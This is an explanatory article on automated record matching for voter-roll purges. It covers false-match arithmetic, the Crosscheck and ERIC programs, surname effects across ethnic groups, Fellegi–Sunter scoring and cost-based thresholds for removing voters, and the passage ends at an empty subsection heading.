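# Unequal error costs when automated record matching acts on people who have no recourse

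## What is automated matching, and why are its errors unequal?

Automated matching uses software to decide whether two records, often from different lists, refer to the same person. Specialists call the task entity resolution or record linkage. Election offices use it to find registered voters who have died, moved away or lost the right to vote. Researchers use it to count the dead in an armed conflict or to tell apart authors in a bibliography, two uses reviewed in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020). Most lists don't carry the same reliable number for each person, so the software has to infer identity from the fields they share, such as name and date of birth, which are known as identifiers. After half a century of work, the problem is "still not completely solved", according to *An Overview of Entity Resolution*.

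Robert Hayes, an invented voter born on 9 May 1974, has no criminal record. Another Robert Hayes with the same birthdate is in prison for burglary two states away. The voter's state obtains a list of people imprisoned for felonies in other states and compares it with its own voter roll. Because the names and birthdates agree, the software scores the pair above its cut-off, and the county election office receives the voter's name for cancellation. The office mails him a letter that gives him thirty days to object, but he is working away from home that month. On the thirty-first day a clerk cancels his registration. Unless he checks his registration before then, he will find out in November, when a poll worker can't find his name.

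Under the Washington Administrative Code, a voter the state believes is in prison for a felony, in Washington or another state, is sent a letter and loses their registration if they don't reply within thirty days. In South Carolina, according to Newberry County's *Convicted Felons*, the state election commission removes people on the courts' lists from the rolls before notifying them. They then have 20 days from the date the notice was mailed to appeal.

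Federal law would not slow Hayes's cancellation much. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 (NVRA) generally requires a state to send a notice and wait through two federal general elections before it removes someone for moving away, but that protection covers only changes of residence. For a criminal conviction, a state may remove a voter "as provided by State law", and the ban on systematic removals in the 90 days before a federal election has an exception for convictions. Hayes has no conviction, so he might argue that the exception doesn't apply to him, but he would first have to learn that he had grounds to. The nearest thing to a warning is in the Justice Department's *NVRA List Maintenance Guidance* (2024, updated October 2026), which lists matching "based solely on first name, last name, and date of birth" among practices that may violate the Act. The guidance creates no legal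 obligations of its own.

### From two lists to a cancelled registration

Someone has to clean the records before software can compare them. One database may hold "123 Main Street" in a single field while another splits it into three, so the software breaks the fields into parts and gives each part a standard spelling. Cleaning can't add information that a list never included. For example, when a federal court convicts someone of a felony, the U.S. attorney must send the person's home state a notice with the person's name, age and address, but the statute doesn't require a date of birth or a Social Security number.

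Next the software chooses which pairs of records to compare, because it can't compare them all. *A Robust and Efficient Pipeline for Enterprise-Level Large-Scale Entity Resolution* (2025) notes that a single list of *n* records contains (*n*² − *n*)/2 possible pairs. Matching two lists of 5 million records against each other gives 25 trillion. The usual shortcut, called blocking or indexing, is to compare only records that agree on some field, such as year of birth. A typing error in that field then prevents the software from comparing two records of the same person.

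Automated matching compares records field by field. The National Research Council's *Improving State Voter Registration Databases* (2010) distinguishes exact agreement, approximate agreement ("Smith" and "Smoth") and equivalence of content ("Bill" and "William"). Exact comparison often helps avoid false matches, but it misses many true ones. If first name, last name and year of birth each contain typing errors 3 percent of the time, a rule that requires every character in all three fields to agree misses about 9 percent of true matches.

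The software then adds up the agreements and disagreements into a score. In a well-designed system, agreement on a rare surname such as Zabrinsky raises the score more than agreement on Smith. If the score is above a threshold, the system treats the two records as the same person. The early designs from the 1950s and 1960s had two cut-offs, and a clerk examined the pairs that scored between them. Many election offices have used a cruder method, a fixed rule about which fields must agree, and Florida's purge before the 2000 election used a loose rule of that kind. The National Research Council found that some offices may have picked their criteria without much thought about error rates. It also said that a search for felons or dead people needs a low rate of false matches, and that how low is a policy choice.

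When there are more than two records, the system also has to group them, and an error can spread. If record A matches B and B matches C, the standard method puts all three together, even if the system never compared A with C. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) gives the example of three restaurant records named "Sakura Sushi", where this chaining merged a business in Portland with one in Seattle. Language models, which some developers now use as matchers, can also make more false matches as a group of records grows. In the main experiment of *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026), six models compared look-alike records of different entities by name and city. As the existing profile grew from one record to sixteen, their rate of false matches rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points. Each false match contaminated the profile and made the next one more likely. On another dataset, which had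 full addresses, no model got significantly worse.

The last step is acting on a match, where practice varies more than the software does. In Oklahoma, the program displays possible matches, county staff compare the details, and the county cancels the registration if there is a "positive match" under Oklahoma Regulations' *Cancellation for felony conviction*. The Texas Secretary of State advises counties not to cancel at once because courts frequently convict people under false names, a problem no matching software can address. Even a flawless comparison can then identify the wrong person, because the name in the court file was not the defendant's.

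### Counting the errors

A matching system can make two kinds of error with a pair of records. A false match joins the records of two different people, as happened to Hayes. A missed match leaves two records of one person unjoined. But the flag, the output that marks a person for possible action, is what matters to the people on the list. A wrongful flag marks someone who should not be acted on, whatever caused the flag.

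Suppose a state searches a roll of 5 million voters for people who are ineligible because of a felony conviction, and 1,000 such people are on it. The counts below are invented, but the proportions are plausible for such a search.

| | Disqualified | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 2,000 | 2,900 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 4,997,000 | 4,997,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 4,999,000 | 5,000,000 |

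The base rate is the share of people on the searched list whom the search is meant to find, here 1,000 in 5 million, or 0.02 percent. The false positive rate is the share of the other people on the list who are flagged by mistake, 2,000 of 4,999,000, or 0.04 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 900 of 2,900, or 31 percent.

So the state could truthfully report that its system handles 99.96 percent of voters correctly, while a clerk who cancelled every flagged registration would be wrong more than two times in three. There is no trick in this. The two rates have different denominators, and the eligible voters outnumber the disqualified by about 5,000 to one, so even a minute error rate among them produces more flags than the real cases do. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of real cases that the system finds and *f* the false positive rate, then

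precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the roll had ten times as many disqualified people, the same software's precision would rise to 82 percent. At the original base rate, a state that wanted 95 percent precision would need to cut the false positive rate to about one in 100,000. An election office can therefore learn very little from a vendor's false positive rate until somebody estimates how many disqualified people are on the roll.

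Precision is also easier to estimate from real cases, because officials review flagged people far more often than they review everyone else. In 2016 the Arkansas Secretary of State sent the clerk of Pulaski County around 2,000 names to remove. According to Prison Legal News, the clerk had checked about 600 of them by August and found 200 people with disqualifying felonies and 119 "innocent bystanders"; the rest needed more work. Precision among the reviewed names was therefore between 33 and 80 percent. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reports that 22 percent of the people flagged by SAVE, a federal program that states use to look for noncitizens on their rolls, were citizens.

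### Four causes of a wrongful flag

Not all of those errors come from bad matching, and it matters which do, because a better matcher can't repair the others.

Hayes's case is the familiar kind of error, in which the system confuses two people. This can happen even when their names differ. VPM News' *Virginia State Police prepares election ‘watch team’ for voter removals* (2023) describes a man who said that Virginia removed him from the voter rolls without notice, although he had never faced a felony charge. The convictions belonged to a defendant with a completely different name.

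A system can also fail to join one person's records, which does harm wherever officials treat a missing match as suspicious. The National Research Council gives the example of a voter registration card for Tom T Bowden and a Social Security record for Taylor T Bowden, with the same birthdate and Social Security number. The Social Security Administration's check for election offices would return "no match found" because it requires an exact first name. That check uses only the last four digits of the Social Security number, and in data from 2007 it found at least one match for 55 percent of queries, compared with about 88 percent for queries with the full number. As far as the council's committee knew, nobody had tested the matching criteria before the service began. At the time, Florida law kept applicants off the voter roll if the match failed.

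A system can also match a person to the right record and still be wrong about him because the record is outdated. In Boone County, Missouri, the Texas Tribune reported, more than half of the voters whom SAVE identified as noncitizens turned out to be citizens. One of them had registered to vote at his own naturalization ceremony, with help from the county clerk's staff. A record made before that ceremony would still list him as a noncitizen.

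Finally, a correct match to a current record can still lead to an error if the rule applied to that record is wrong. Virginia removed nearly 3,400 voters from its rolls before its November 2023 election because, as VPM News reported, the state had "misclassified" probation violations as disqualifying felony convictions. A stricter matching threshold would not have prevented any of these removals.

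### Who pays for each error

When an election office searches for disqualified voters, each one it misses is a failure at its own task. The office may never learn that it missed someone who doesn't vote, but if a prisoner's ballot is found in the count, journalists and legislators will ask the office to explain it.

A wrongful flag does the office almost no immediate harm. The harm falls on an absent third party, someone whom the system affects but who neither operates nor uses it and has no say in the decision. Hayes didn't choose the software, set the threshold or see the list. A person in that position is protected by recourse, meaning a practical way to learn of the decision, contest it and have it undone in time, and all three parts have to work. ProPublica reported that Mary Howard-Elley, an eligible Texas voter, discovered that her registration was gone only when reporters called her.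 The county's registration manager then wrongly told her that she had missed the deadline and could not vote. State law required the county to reinstate her immediately.

A case in Mississippi shows how an error can harm a voter but none of the people who might have prevented it. In 2025 the secretary of state's office gave all the state's counties address data from the credit bureau Experian, which had said that it does not verify residency. Mississippi Today's *Secretary of state’s push to use unverified addresses from credit agency* describes the case of Thomas Minor, who had lived at his registered address for eight years. The data placed him in a town about 160 miles away where he had never been. His county made him inactive in August and mailed the notice to the wrong town. The letter came back undeliverable two months later, which was some evidence against the new address, yet he was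 still inactive when he went to vote in the March 2026 primary. Poll workers gave him unfamiliar paperwork, and he left for his shift without voting. Secretary of State Michael Watson later said that checking the data was the county commissioners' job; Nguyen and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Mississippi’s outlier election laws face new scrutiny after tight U.S. Senate race*, quote him as saying "I cannot make an election commissioner do his or her job."

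This imbalance is not inevitable. When Oregon and Washington matched their voter rolls in 2008 and wrote to 1,312 voters along their border, they left a voter's registration unchanged if the voter didn't reply, according to the MIT Election Lab. Operators also sometimes face consequences for wrongful flags. After Kentucky removed 8,105 people in 2006 based on matches with South Carolina and Tennessee, a court made the state restore them all.

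But that kind of correction depends on somebody noticing the error. A silent false positive is a wrongful flag that was acted on and that no complaint, test or record brings to the operator's notice. Minor would have remained one if he had skipped the primary. In Kentucky, 259 of the 8,105 people removed came to vote at a primary a month later. That is about 3 percent, though the MIT Election Lab gives the error rate as 10 percent. Neither figure can include eligible voters who stayed at home that day. *Study uncovers flaws in process for maintaining state voter rolls* (2021) reports that at least 4 percent of the people whom Wisconsin listed as suspected movers voted in 2018 from the address that the state thought they had left. This figure is also a minimum because it leaves out wrongly listed people who did not vote.

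## Why do people with common names get matched to strangers?

In 2012 Texas compared its voter roll with Social Security death records and listed about 68,000 registered voters as possibly dead. One of them was James Harris Jr. of Harris County, who hadn't missed a presidential election since Nixon's time. The dead man was a different James Harris, from Arkansas. In testimony to Congress for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Ho (2017, *Written Statement of Dale Ho*) blames inaccurate matching rules. But even a rule that required the same first name, last name and birthdate would produce some false matches, and we can estimate roughly how many.

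### Counting coincidences

Suppose *n* people on a list share a first and last name, and each is equally likely to have any of *D* birthdates. They form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. In any one pair, the chance that both people have the same birthdate is 1 in *D*, so

expected chance matches = *n*(*n* − 1) / 2*D*.

If birthdates are spread evenly over 20,000 days, or about 55 years, a name held by 1,000 voters gives about 25 pairs of strangers with the same name and birthdate. A name held by 10,000 voters gives about 2,500 such pairs, because ten times as many people make about a hundred times as many pairs. The same reasoning explains the birthday problem, in which a room of 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday because 23 people make 253 pairs.

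The risk to any one voter grows more slowly. Someone with 999 namesakes on the list has about a 5 percent chance of sharing a birthdate with at least one of them, and with 9,999 namesakes the chance is 39 percent.

A search for disqualified voters compares two lists. If *a* people on one list and *b* different people on the other share a name, the expected number of chance matches is *ab*/*D*. Suppose Robert Hayes, the invented voter whose registration a clerk cancelled, lives in a state with 400 voters of that name, and the list of out-of-state prisoners has 50. Even if nobody is on both lists, the state should expect one false match.

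### Uneven birthdates

The formula uses 1/*D* when all *D* dates are equally likely. If date *d* instead has probability *p<sub>d</sub>*, 1/*D* becomes Σ*p<sub>d</sub>*². For a given number of dates, this sum is smallest when all dates are equally likely, so any unevenness in their probabilities adds chance matches.

Names go in and out of fashion, so people who share a name are often born around the same time. If all 1,000 holders of a name were born in the same decade, they would share about 3,650 possible birthdates, and the expected number of chance matches would rise from 25 to 137. Birthdates also cluster within a year, though less strongly. More births happen on weekdays than at weekends, women named June tend to have June birthdays, and many Josefinas were born on 19 March, the name's feast day.

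Default birthdates make false matches more common. Some offices enter a placeholder when they don't know a birthdate, so all the records with that placeholder appear to share a birthday. If 50 of 1,000 records have the same default date, those 50 alone form 1,225 pairs with matching birthdates. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) found in *One Person, One Vote* that 14 percent of the votes in a national file for 2012 belonged to people with a birthday listed as the first of the month, when about 3 percent would be normal.

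### How many people really vote twice?

Michael McDonald and Justin Levitt applied this arithmetic to elections in *Seeing Double Voting* (2008). They found hundreds of pairs of voting records from New Jersey in 2004 that agreed on name and birthdate, and simulated how many such pairs chance alone would produce. According to Goel and colleagues, they found 884 pairs and estimated that 300 to 500 people had voted twice. An earlier draft of the Goel paper, *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2017), instead reports that they found 761 pairs and expected 487 by chance, which is more than half. McDonald and Levitt could not tell whether the remaining pairs were people who had voted twice or whether their method had underestimated coincidence.

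McDonald and Levitt drew each simulated voter's birth year from the age distribution of all voters, which ignores how the popularity of names varies by generation. When Goel and colleagues applied that method to national data, it gave an estimate of about 200,000 double votes, roughly ten times their own.

Their version starts from a file of 126 million voting records that the data vendor TargetSmart compiled for the 2012 presidential election. They removed everyone with a first-of-the-month birthday. They also removed seven states where suspiciously many people with the same name and birthdate lived at the same address, probably fathers and sons to whom an office had given one birthdate. That left 104 million records, which they sorted into groups with the same first name, last name and year of birth. For a group of *n* records in which *m* pairs share a birthday, the estimated number of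 double voters is

*m* − [*n*(*n* − 1)/2] × Σ*p<sub>b</sub>*²,

apart from a divisor very close to 1. Here *p<sub>b</sub>* is the probability of birthday *b* for someone with that first name born in that year. The researchers estimated it from the days of the week on which people are born and from the birthdays of everyone else with the name. For rare names they leaned on the pattern for all voters, because a handful of Madeleines can't show when Madeleines are usually born.

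The 104 million records contained 763,133 matching pairs. The researchers subtracted the coincidences they expected, which left an estimated 21,724 double votes (standard error 1,728). So about 97 percent of the pairs were two different people. They then multiplied the estimate by 1.53 to account for the records they had dropped. The factor is that large because a double vote disappears from the data if either of its two records is dropped. This gave an estimated 33,346 double votes among 129 million, or about one in 4,000.

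Even that estimate is probably too high, because the voting records contain mistakes. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina legislator, appeared to have voted in both Carolinas in 2004 because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book on the line for his old registration. Goel and colleagues estimated that 1.6 million of the voters in their sample had a second registration in another state. If clerks wrongly marked 1.3 percent of those second registrations as having voted, they would create about 21,000 false double votes, enough to account for nearly the whole estimate.

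To find out how often clerks make that mistake, the researchers compared poll books with the electronic file in 47 randomly chosen Philadelphia precincts for the 2010 midterm election. Among registrations with no vote in the poll book, 1 percent had an electronic record of voting. If that rate held nationally, the estimate would fall to about 10,000 double votes, or one in 13,000, but Philadelphia's error rate may be above or below the national average. The audit also could not catch errors in the poll book itself, like the one involving Jeter's mother. A mistyped birthdate can instead hide a real double vote, though the researchers found that a 1 percent error rate in birthdates would lower their estimate by only 2 to 3 percent.

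### Interstate Crosscheck

While researchers were estimating how many matches were coincidences, election offices were receiving individual matches, with names. The Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck Program began in 2005, when Kansas, Iowa, Missouri and Nebraska agreed to compare their voter rolls. According to the MIT Election Lab, the program at first required first, middle and last names and dates of birth to match exactly. It later dropped the middle-name requirement. By 2012 the Kansas secretary of state's office was comparing more than 45 million records from 15 states, and in 2013 it circulated a count of 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters". The political commentator Dick Morris cited Crosscheck as evidence that more than a million people had voted twice.

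Crosscheck's own data contained the means to check that claim. It sent states the last four digits of each voter's Social Security number where they were available, although it didn't use them for matching. Two strangers with the same name and birthdate have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of also sharing those digits. Iowa gave Goel and colleagues its list of 100,140 pairs from 2012, with a note of whether the digits agreed. Both numbers were known for 34,900 pairs:

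| Which registrations were used to vote in 2012 | Same digits (one person) | Different digits (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the earlier registration | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the later one, or dates unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| Total | 25,987 | 8,913 |

In this group, Crosscheck had a precision of about 74 percent for finding duplicate registrations but only 0.5 percent for finding people who voted twice, even though the matching rule was the same. People who move often leave an old registration behind, but they hardly ever vote with it. When an official selects the pairs in which both registrations voted, nearly all the true duplicates are therefore excluded, and most of the remaining pairs belong to two different people. The birthdate model, run without the Social Security digits, had predicted a precision of 0.6 percent for Iowa's matches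 with the other states, which is close enough to 0.5 percent to give good reason to trust the model elsewhere.

Crosscheck's guide advised states to cancel the registration with the earlier date when the Social Security digits agreed and the middle names were consistent. But some states reset the date whenever a voter updates a record and others never do, so the active registration of someone who moves away and later returns can have the earlier date. In the table, 2,542 people cast their only vote from the earlier registration. Following the guide would have put these seemingly legitimate votes at risk to prevent 7 double votes, a ratio of more than 300 to one.

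Those 2,542 people each had two registrations, and the rule picked the wrong one. None of them had been confused with a stranger. The ratio also rests on only seven double votes, so it could easily have been different. In the 2014 data, it is 2,018 to 9, or about 220 to one. Some people would also discover the cancellation in time to fix it, so not every vote at risk would be lost. Even with ten times as many double votes, though, the rule would have endangered about 36 legitimate votes for each double vote it stopped.

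A looser version of the rule would do more damage. The Indiana law at issue in *Common Cause Indiana v. Lawson* directed local officials to cancel the earlier registration when only the first name, last name and birthdate matched. That rule would also put the strangers in the right-hand column at risk, including the 1,678 who voted from the earlier registration in a pair and up to 1,476 more from pairs in which both people voted. Adding them brings the ratio to about 800 to one. This calculation omits nearly two-thirds of Iowa's pairs because at least one Social Security number was unknown.

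Many accounts of Crosscheck give the ratio as 200 to one, a figure from the 2017 draft by Goel and colleagues. That draft used fewer states and counted only pairs with consistent middle names as well as the same digits. Under this stricter test, there were 585 votes at risk and 3 double votes prevented. Both ratios describe the same problem, but journalists and advocates often misread the older one. Ho, for example, took it to mean that Crosscheck wrongly flagged people as potential double voters more than 99 percent of the time because of poor matching. The ratio doesn't measure false matches, though by coincidence 99 percent is about right for pairs in which both registrations were used to vote. For the list as a whole, the rate of false matches was closer to a quarter.

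Crosscheck's guide warned states that "a significant number of apparent double votes are false positives". But in 2013 the Virginia State Board of Elections told local officials that the results were "extremely accurate" and that every match included the last four digits of the Social Security number, which was untrue. The board also said that appearing on the list was legally sufficient grounds for cancellation. The following year, election officials in Ada County, Idaho, mistakenly cancelled every registration that Crosscheck had flagged there. Neither the state nor the voters knew. A school district superintendent found out when she went to vote for a school bond, and the county eventually reinstated more than 750 people.

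Several states left Crosscheck because its matches were poor. A spokesman for Oregon's secretary of state called the data "unreliable", and Minnesota decided not to join because of the risk of false positives. Staff in New Hampshire spent 817 hours checking the 2017 results and found no widespread double voting. But a leak of voters' data finally stopped the program. In 2017 public records requests revealed an insecure server and passwords shared by email, and the names, birthdates and partial Social Security numbers of 945 voters became public. The ACLU of Kansas sued over voters' privacy, and in 2019 Kansas agreed to suspend the program, which has been dormant since.

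### ERIC and the value of another identifier

The best way to avoid coincidental matches is to compare another identifier. Among 10,000 people with the same name, chance produces about 2,500 pairs with the same birthdate. If the software also requires the last four digits of the Social Security number to match, the expected number of pairs falls to 0.25.

The Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), which seven states founded in 2012, works on that principle. Its members submit motor vehicle records as well as voter rolls. ERIC's *Technology and Security Brief* (2018) lists the fields they must send when they have them: name, address, driver's license or state ID number, last four Social Security digits, date of birth and date of the record's latest activity. Phone numbers and email addresses are optional. Before the data leave a state, software converts the license and Social Security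 numbers into scrambled codes through a one-way process called hashing. Equal numbers produce equal codes, so ERIC's software can compare them without receiving the numbers. But a single mistyped digit changes the whole code, so the software can't detect that two numbers are almost the same.

The motor vehicle records also let the software connect voter records that have too little in common to match directly. In ERIC's example, a mailing address on a license record links two registrations. This reduces missed matches, but it depends on the link being correct. The same kind of chaining merged the sushi restaurants in Portland and Seattle.

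Matching on more identifiers doesn't help when the records do belong to the same person but the conclusion drawn from them is wrong. For example, the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC) supplied Wisconsin's list of suspected movers, some of whom still voted from the addresses they had supposedly left.

Nine states, including Florida, Texas, Ohio and Virginia, have left ERIC since its membership peaked in 2022. It had 25 members in May 2025, counting the District of Columbia. In the autumn of 2026, Rice (2026) reported in *Georgia’s GOP-controlled election board wants DOJ to investigate nonpartisan voter roll maintenance* that Georgia's election board had asked the Justice Department to investigate ERIC. Some of the states that left now exchange voter files through agreements with Alabama, which started its own database in 2023. The MIT Election Lab found little public information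 about how the files are matched. If the matching relies on names and birthdates alone, it will produce false matches at the rate Crosscheck did.

### Surnames and ethnic groups

Chance matches are more common in groups that share fewer surnames. In the 2010 census about 1.17 million people were named Garcia, and 92 percent of them were Hispanic, so roughly one Hispanic resident in 47 was a Garcia. Smith was the country's most common surname, with 2.44 million holders, but only about one white resident in 114 was a Smith. Two Hispanic residents picked at random were therefore nearly six times as likely to both be Garcias as two white residents were to both be Smiths. Surnames are also concentrated among Black Americans, about one in 49 of whom was a Williams, though almost as many white people had that name.

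A voter's risk of being mistaken for a stranger depends on how many people on the lists have the same full name, whatever their ethnicity. A Garcia is therefore no more at risk than a Smith, since there are twice as many Smiths. Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans face a higher risk as groups because a larger share of them have one of the very common names. The Center for American Progress Action Fund, a liberal advocacy group, put the share with a common surname at 50 percent for people of color and 30 percent for white people, although the gap depends on how "common" is defined.

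The same group reported that Crosscheck's lists overrepresented Black voters by 45 percent, Asian voters by 31 percent and Hispanic voters by 24 percent, and underrepresented white voters by 8 percent. The journalist Greg Palast, who examined lists from some of the states, argued in *Rolling Stone* in 2016 that the program threatened Democratic-leaning groups and that Republicans intended it to. Both claims are based on who was on the lists, not on who lost their registrations, and many states did little or nothing with the names. The overrepresentation also does not prove that false matches caused it. In Iowa, about three-quarters of the pairs that could be checked were real duplicates, so a group that moves between states more often would also appear on the lists more often. A direct test would compare ethnic groups among the pairs with different Social Security digits, and then among the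 people who lost their registrations.

The surname effect probably causes some disparity in false matches, and the Texas search that flagged James Harris is consistent with this. The *Houston Chronicle*, whose investigation Ho cites, found that voters in eight heavily minority districts were twice as likely as voters statewide to be on the list of the possibly dead. That count also included everyone flagged, not only those falsely matched, and it compared districts rather than individuals.

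## How does a similarity score become a decision, and where should the threshold lie?

Two records with the same surname and birthdate may belong to one person or to two. The standard statistical method for weighing such evidence comes from Fellegi and Sunter's 1969 paper, *A Theory for Record Linkage*.

### Agreement as evidence

The Fellegi–Sunter model uses two probabilities for each identifier. The probability *m* is the chance that the identifier agrees if both records belong to one person. It is less than 1 because people change their names and clerks make typing errors. The probability *u* is the chance that the identifier agrees by coincidence if the records belong to different people. Agreement multiplies the evidence for a match by *m*/*u*, and disagreement multiplies it by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). Software usually adds the logarithms of these ratios. With base-2 logarithms, each extra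 point doubles the evidence.

Some of the figures below come from Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free matching software from the UK Ministry of Justice. The rest are invented.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Points if it agrees | Points if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | +8 | −4 |
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.00005 | +14 | −6 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | +1 | −6 |

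Suppose an office accepts pairs above 20 points as matches, rejects those below 8 and gives the rest to a clerk. Two records that agree on all three fields score 23, so the software joins them. If only the surnames differ, as they might after a marriage, the score is 11 and a clerk looks at the pair. If only the birthdates differ, the score is 3 and the software rejects the pair.

An office first decides what share of non-matching pairs it will tolerate joining, and what share of matching pairs it will tolerate rejecting. Fellegi and Sunter proved that if *m* and *u* are correct, this kind of rule meets both limits with the least expensive manual work for clerks. They also pointed out that an office that tolerates more errors can move the two thresholds together until they meet and do without clerks.

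Neither limit guarantees that most matches are correct. Suppose the invented state with 5 million voters, 1,000 of them disqualified, compares its roll with a list of 625,000 out-of-state prisoners, which makes about 3.1 trillion pairs. If the software wrongly links one in every billion non-matching pairs, it will produce about 3,100 false matches and at most 1,000 true ones.

### Why "Smith" should count for less

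In 2010 about one American in 126 was named Smith. If one record has that surname, a stranger's record has a 1 in 126 chance of having it too, so agreement on Smith adds about 7 points to the score. Agreement on a surname held by only 2,440 people, a thousandth as many, adds about 17. Fellegi and Sunter's original formulas already gave rarer names more weight. An office can use these formulas without listing every name by weighting the common ones separately and pooling the rest.

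If software gives every surname the same average weight, Smiths get too many points, which creates false matches, and people with rare surnames get too few, which creates missed matches. A fixed rule like Crosscheck's has the same weakness. According to Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments*, the ministry's software can correct for name frequency, but only if the user turns the correction on.

The correction can go wrong when a name is rare because it is misspelled. Two records with the first name "Siohban", a misspelling of Siobhan, would get a huge bonus, although they may belong to different people named Siobhan. Splink therefore lets users limit the bonus for very rare values.

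### From a score to a probability

How much evidence an office needs depends on how rare matches were before it compared anything. Bayes' theorem puts the two together:

odds of a match = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

A pair's likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios for all the fields. Suppose two lists cover the same 10,000 people. They form 100 million pairs, of which 10,000 are matches, so the prior odds of a match are about 1 to 10,000. A pair with a likelihood ratio of 100,000 then has odds of 10 to 1 of being a match, or a probability of about 91 percent.

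A search for disqualified voters starts from far longer odds. In the invented state, there are 1,000 true matches among 3.1 trillion pairs, or about 1 in 3.1 billion. Robert Hayes shares his full name with 1 in 12,500 voters (400 of 5 million), and a stranger has a 1 in 20,000 chance of sharing his birthdate. If we ignore typing errors, agreement on both gives a likelihood ratio of 12,500 × 20,000, or 250 million. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of only 0.08 to 1 that he is the prisoner, a probability of about 7 percent.

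Counting people gives the same answer. Chance alone should produce one false match for this name. If disqualified voters have the name at a rate of one in 12,500, the state should expect 0.08 true matches among the 1,000 of them. For a full name that only four voters have, the same agreement would give odds of 8 to 1 that the match is true, or a probability of 89 percent. Software that ignores name frequency gives both pairs the same score, so no threshold on that score can accept the second pair and reject the first.

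Some scores look like probabilities but leave out the prior odds. Health Samurai, which sells software for matching patient records, converts the total points into a number between 0 and 1 as if a match and a non-match were equally likely beforehand. In its documentation, the company advises users to treat the number as a ranking score. That advice matters because the formula would give the Hayes pair a score of 0.999999996.

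### The least-cost threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a person should be removed from a list. Let *C*<sub>wrong</sub> be the cost of removing someone who should stay, and *C*<sub>miss</sub> the cost of leaving someone who should go. Removal has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>wrong</sub>, and leaving the person alone has an expected cost of *pC*<sub>miss</sub>. Removal is the cheaper choice only if (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>wrong</sub> < *pC*<sub>miss</sub>, which rearranges to

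*p* > *C*<sub>wrong</sub> / (*C*<sub>wrong</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>).

The office should act only if the odds that a match is correct exceed the cost ratio. The pair with odds of 10 to 1 has about a 91 percent chance of being a correct match. If a wrongful removal is 5 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 83 percent and the office should act. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99 percent and the office should not act, even though the match is probably correct.

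Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, allowing correct decisions to have costs too. He also warned against measuring costs from different baselines. For example, an office counts the same vote twice if it treats losing the vote as a cost of removal and keeping it as a benefit of doing nothing.

The right size for the ratio has to be decided separately, but the formula shows what happens when an operator ignores the people it acts on. If the office loses nothing from a wrongful removal and counts only its own losses, *C*<sub>wrong</sub> is zero and so is the threshold. The office then minimizes its losses by removing everyone who has any chance of being disqualified.

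Users of the formula can also easily put in the wrong probability. Matching software estimates how likely it is that two records belong to the same person, while *p* is the probability that the person should be removed. The two differ when a record is outdated or a court has convicted someone under a false name. If 5 percent of correctly matched people should stay on the list for such reasons, *p* can't exceed 95 percent. With a cost ratio of 100, no match score would then justify removing anyone without further checks.

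The cost-based approach is older than the Fellegi–Sunter paper. *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* (Tepping, 1968) applied it to magazine subscriptions. Staff at one publisher estimated that wrongly linking an order to an existing subscriber cost $6.01 and that missing a true link cost $2.59. If the publisher could only link or not link, the threshold would have been a 70 percent probability of a match. But it could also link the records provisionally and look for more information, at a cost of $0.41 if the link was right and $1.13 if it was wrong. This raised the threshold for an outright link to 92 percent. On a sample of about 192,000 pairs, Tepping estimated that the least-cost rule would cut the total cost of errors and checking from $1,800 to about $950.

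An election office can usually take a similar middle option and ask the prison for a photograph or the last four digits of a Social Security number. If the digits agreed, the odds that Hayes was a true match would rise from 0.08:1 to about 800:1, enough to pass even the stricter threshold. If they disagreed, the office could be nearly sure that it had the wrong man. When such a check is easy, an office has little reason to cancel a registration based on a name and birthdate alone.

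### When the probabilities are wrong

The least-cost rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the pairs given a 90 percent probability really are matches. The usual version of the Fellegi–Sunter model treats fields as independent, and Elkan notes that classifiers that do this tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025) describes the same problem in matching, where software tends to overestimate the probability that two records match. An office that uses those probabilities to predict how many false matches it will make will therefore underestimate the number.

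Small errors in the estimated chance of a match matter most when the cost ratio is high. Suppose the ratio is 100 and the software gives a pair of records a 99.5 percent chance of matching when the true figure is 95 percent. The office would remove the person, at an expected cost about five times that of doing nothing. An office would have to check about 300 randomly chosen matches and find no mistakes to be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of its matches are false.

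*A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage* (Belin and Rubin, 1995) proposed a way to estimate the rate of false matches at every possible threshold. But a Census Bureau paper, *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (2007), concluded that estimating the rates of both false matches and missed matches is "likely impossible" in general without pairs whose true status is known, and very hard even with them. According to *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024), choosing thresholds in practice is subjective and relies on manual review or on comparing results at different cut-offs.

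The older methods can work very well in favorable conditions. *Accuracy of Probabilistic Linkage Using the Enhanced Matching System for Public Health and Epidemiological Studies* tested a system on English health records, hiding patients' National Health Service (NHS) numbers from the software and then using them to check its matches. After manual review, only 2 of the 1,068 matches appeared to be false, and those may have been correct matches with a mistyped NHS number. But a search for a few disqualified voters by name and birthdate lacks three advantages this test had: about one record in six had a true match, the records included addresses, and people checked the results.

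#### Twins, fathers and sons

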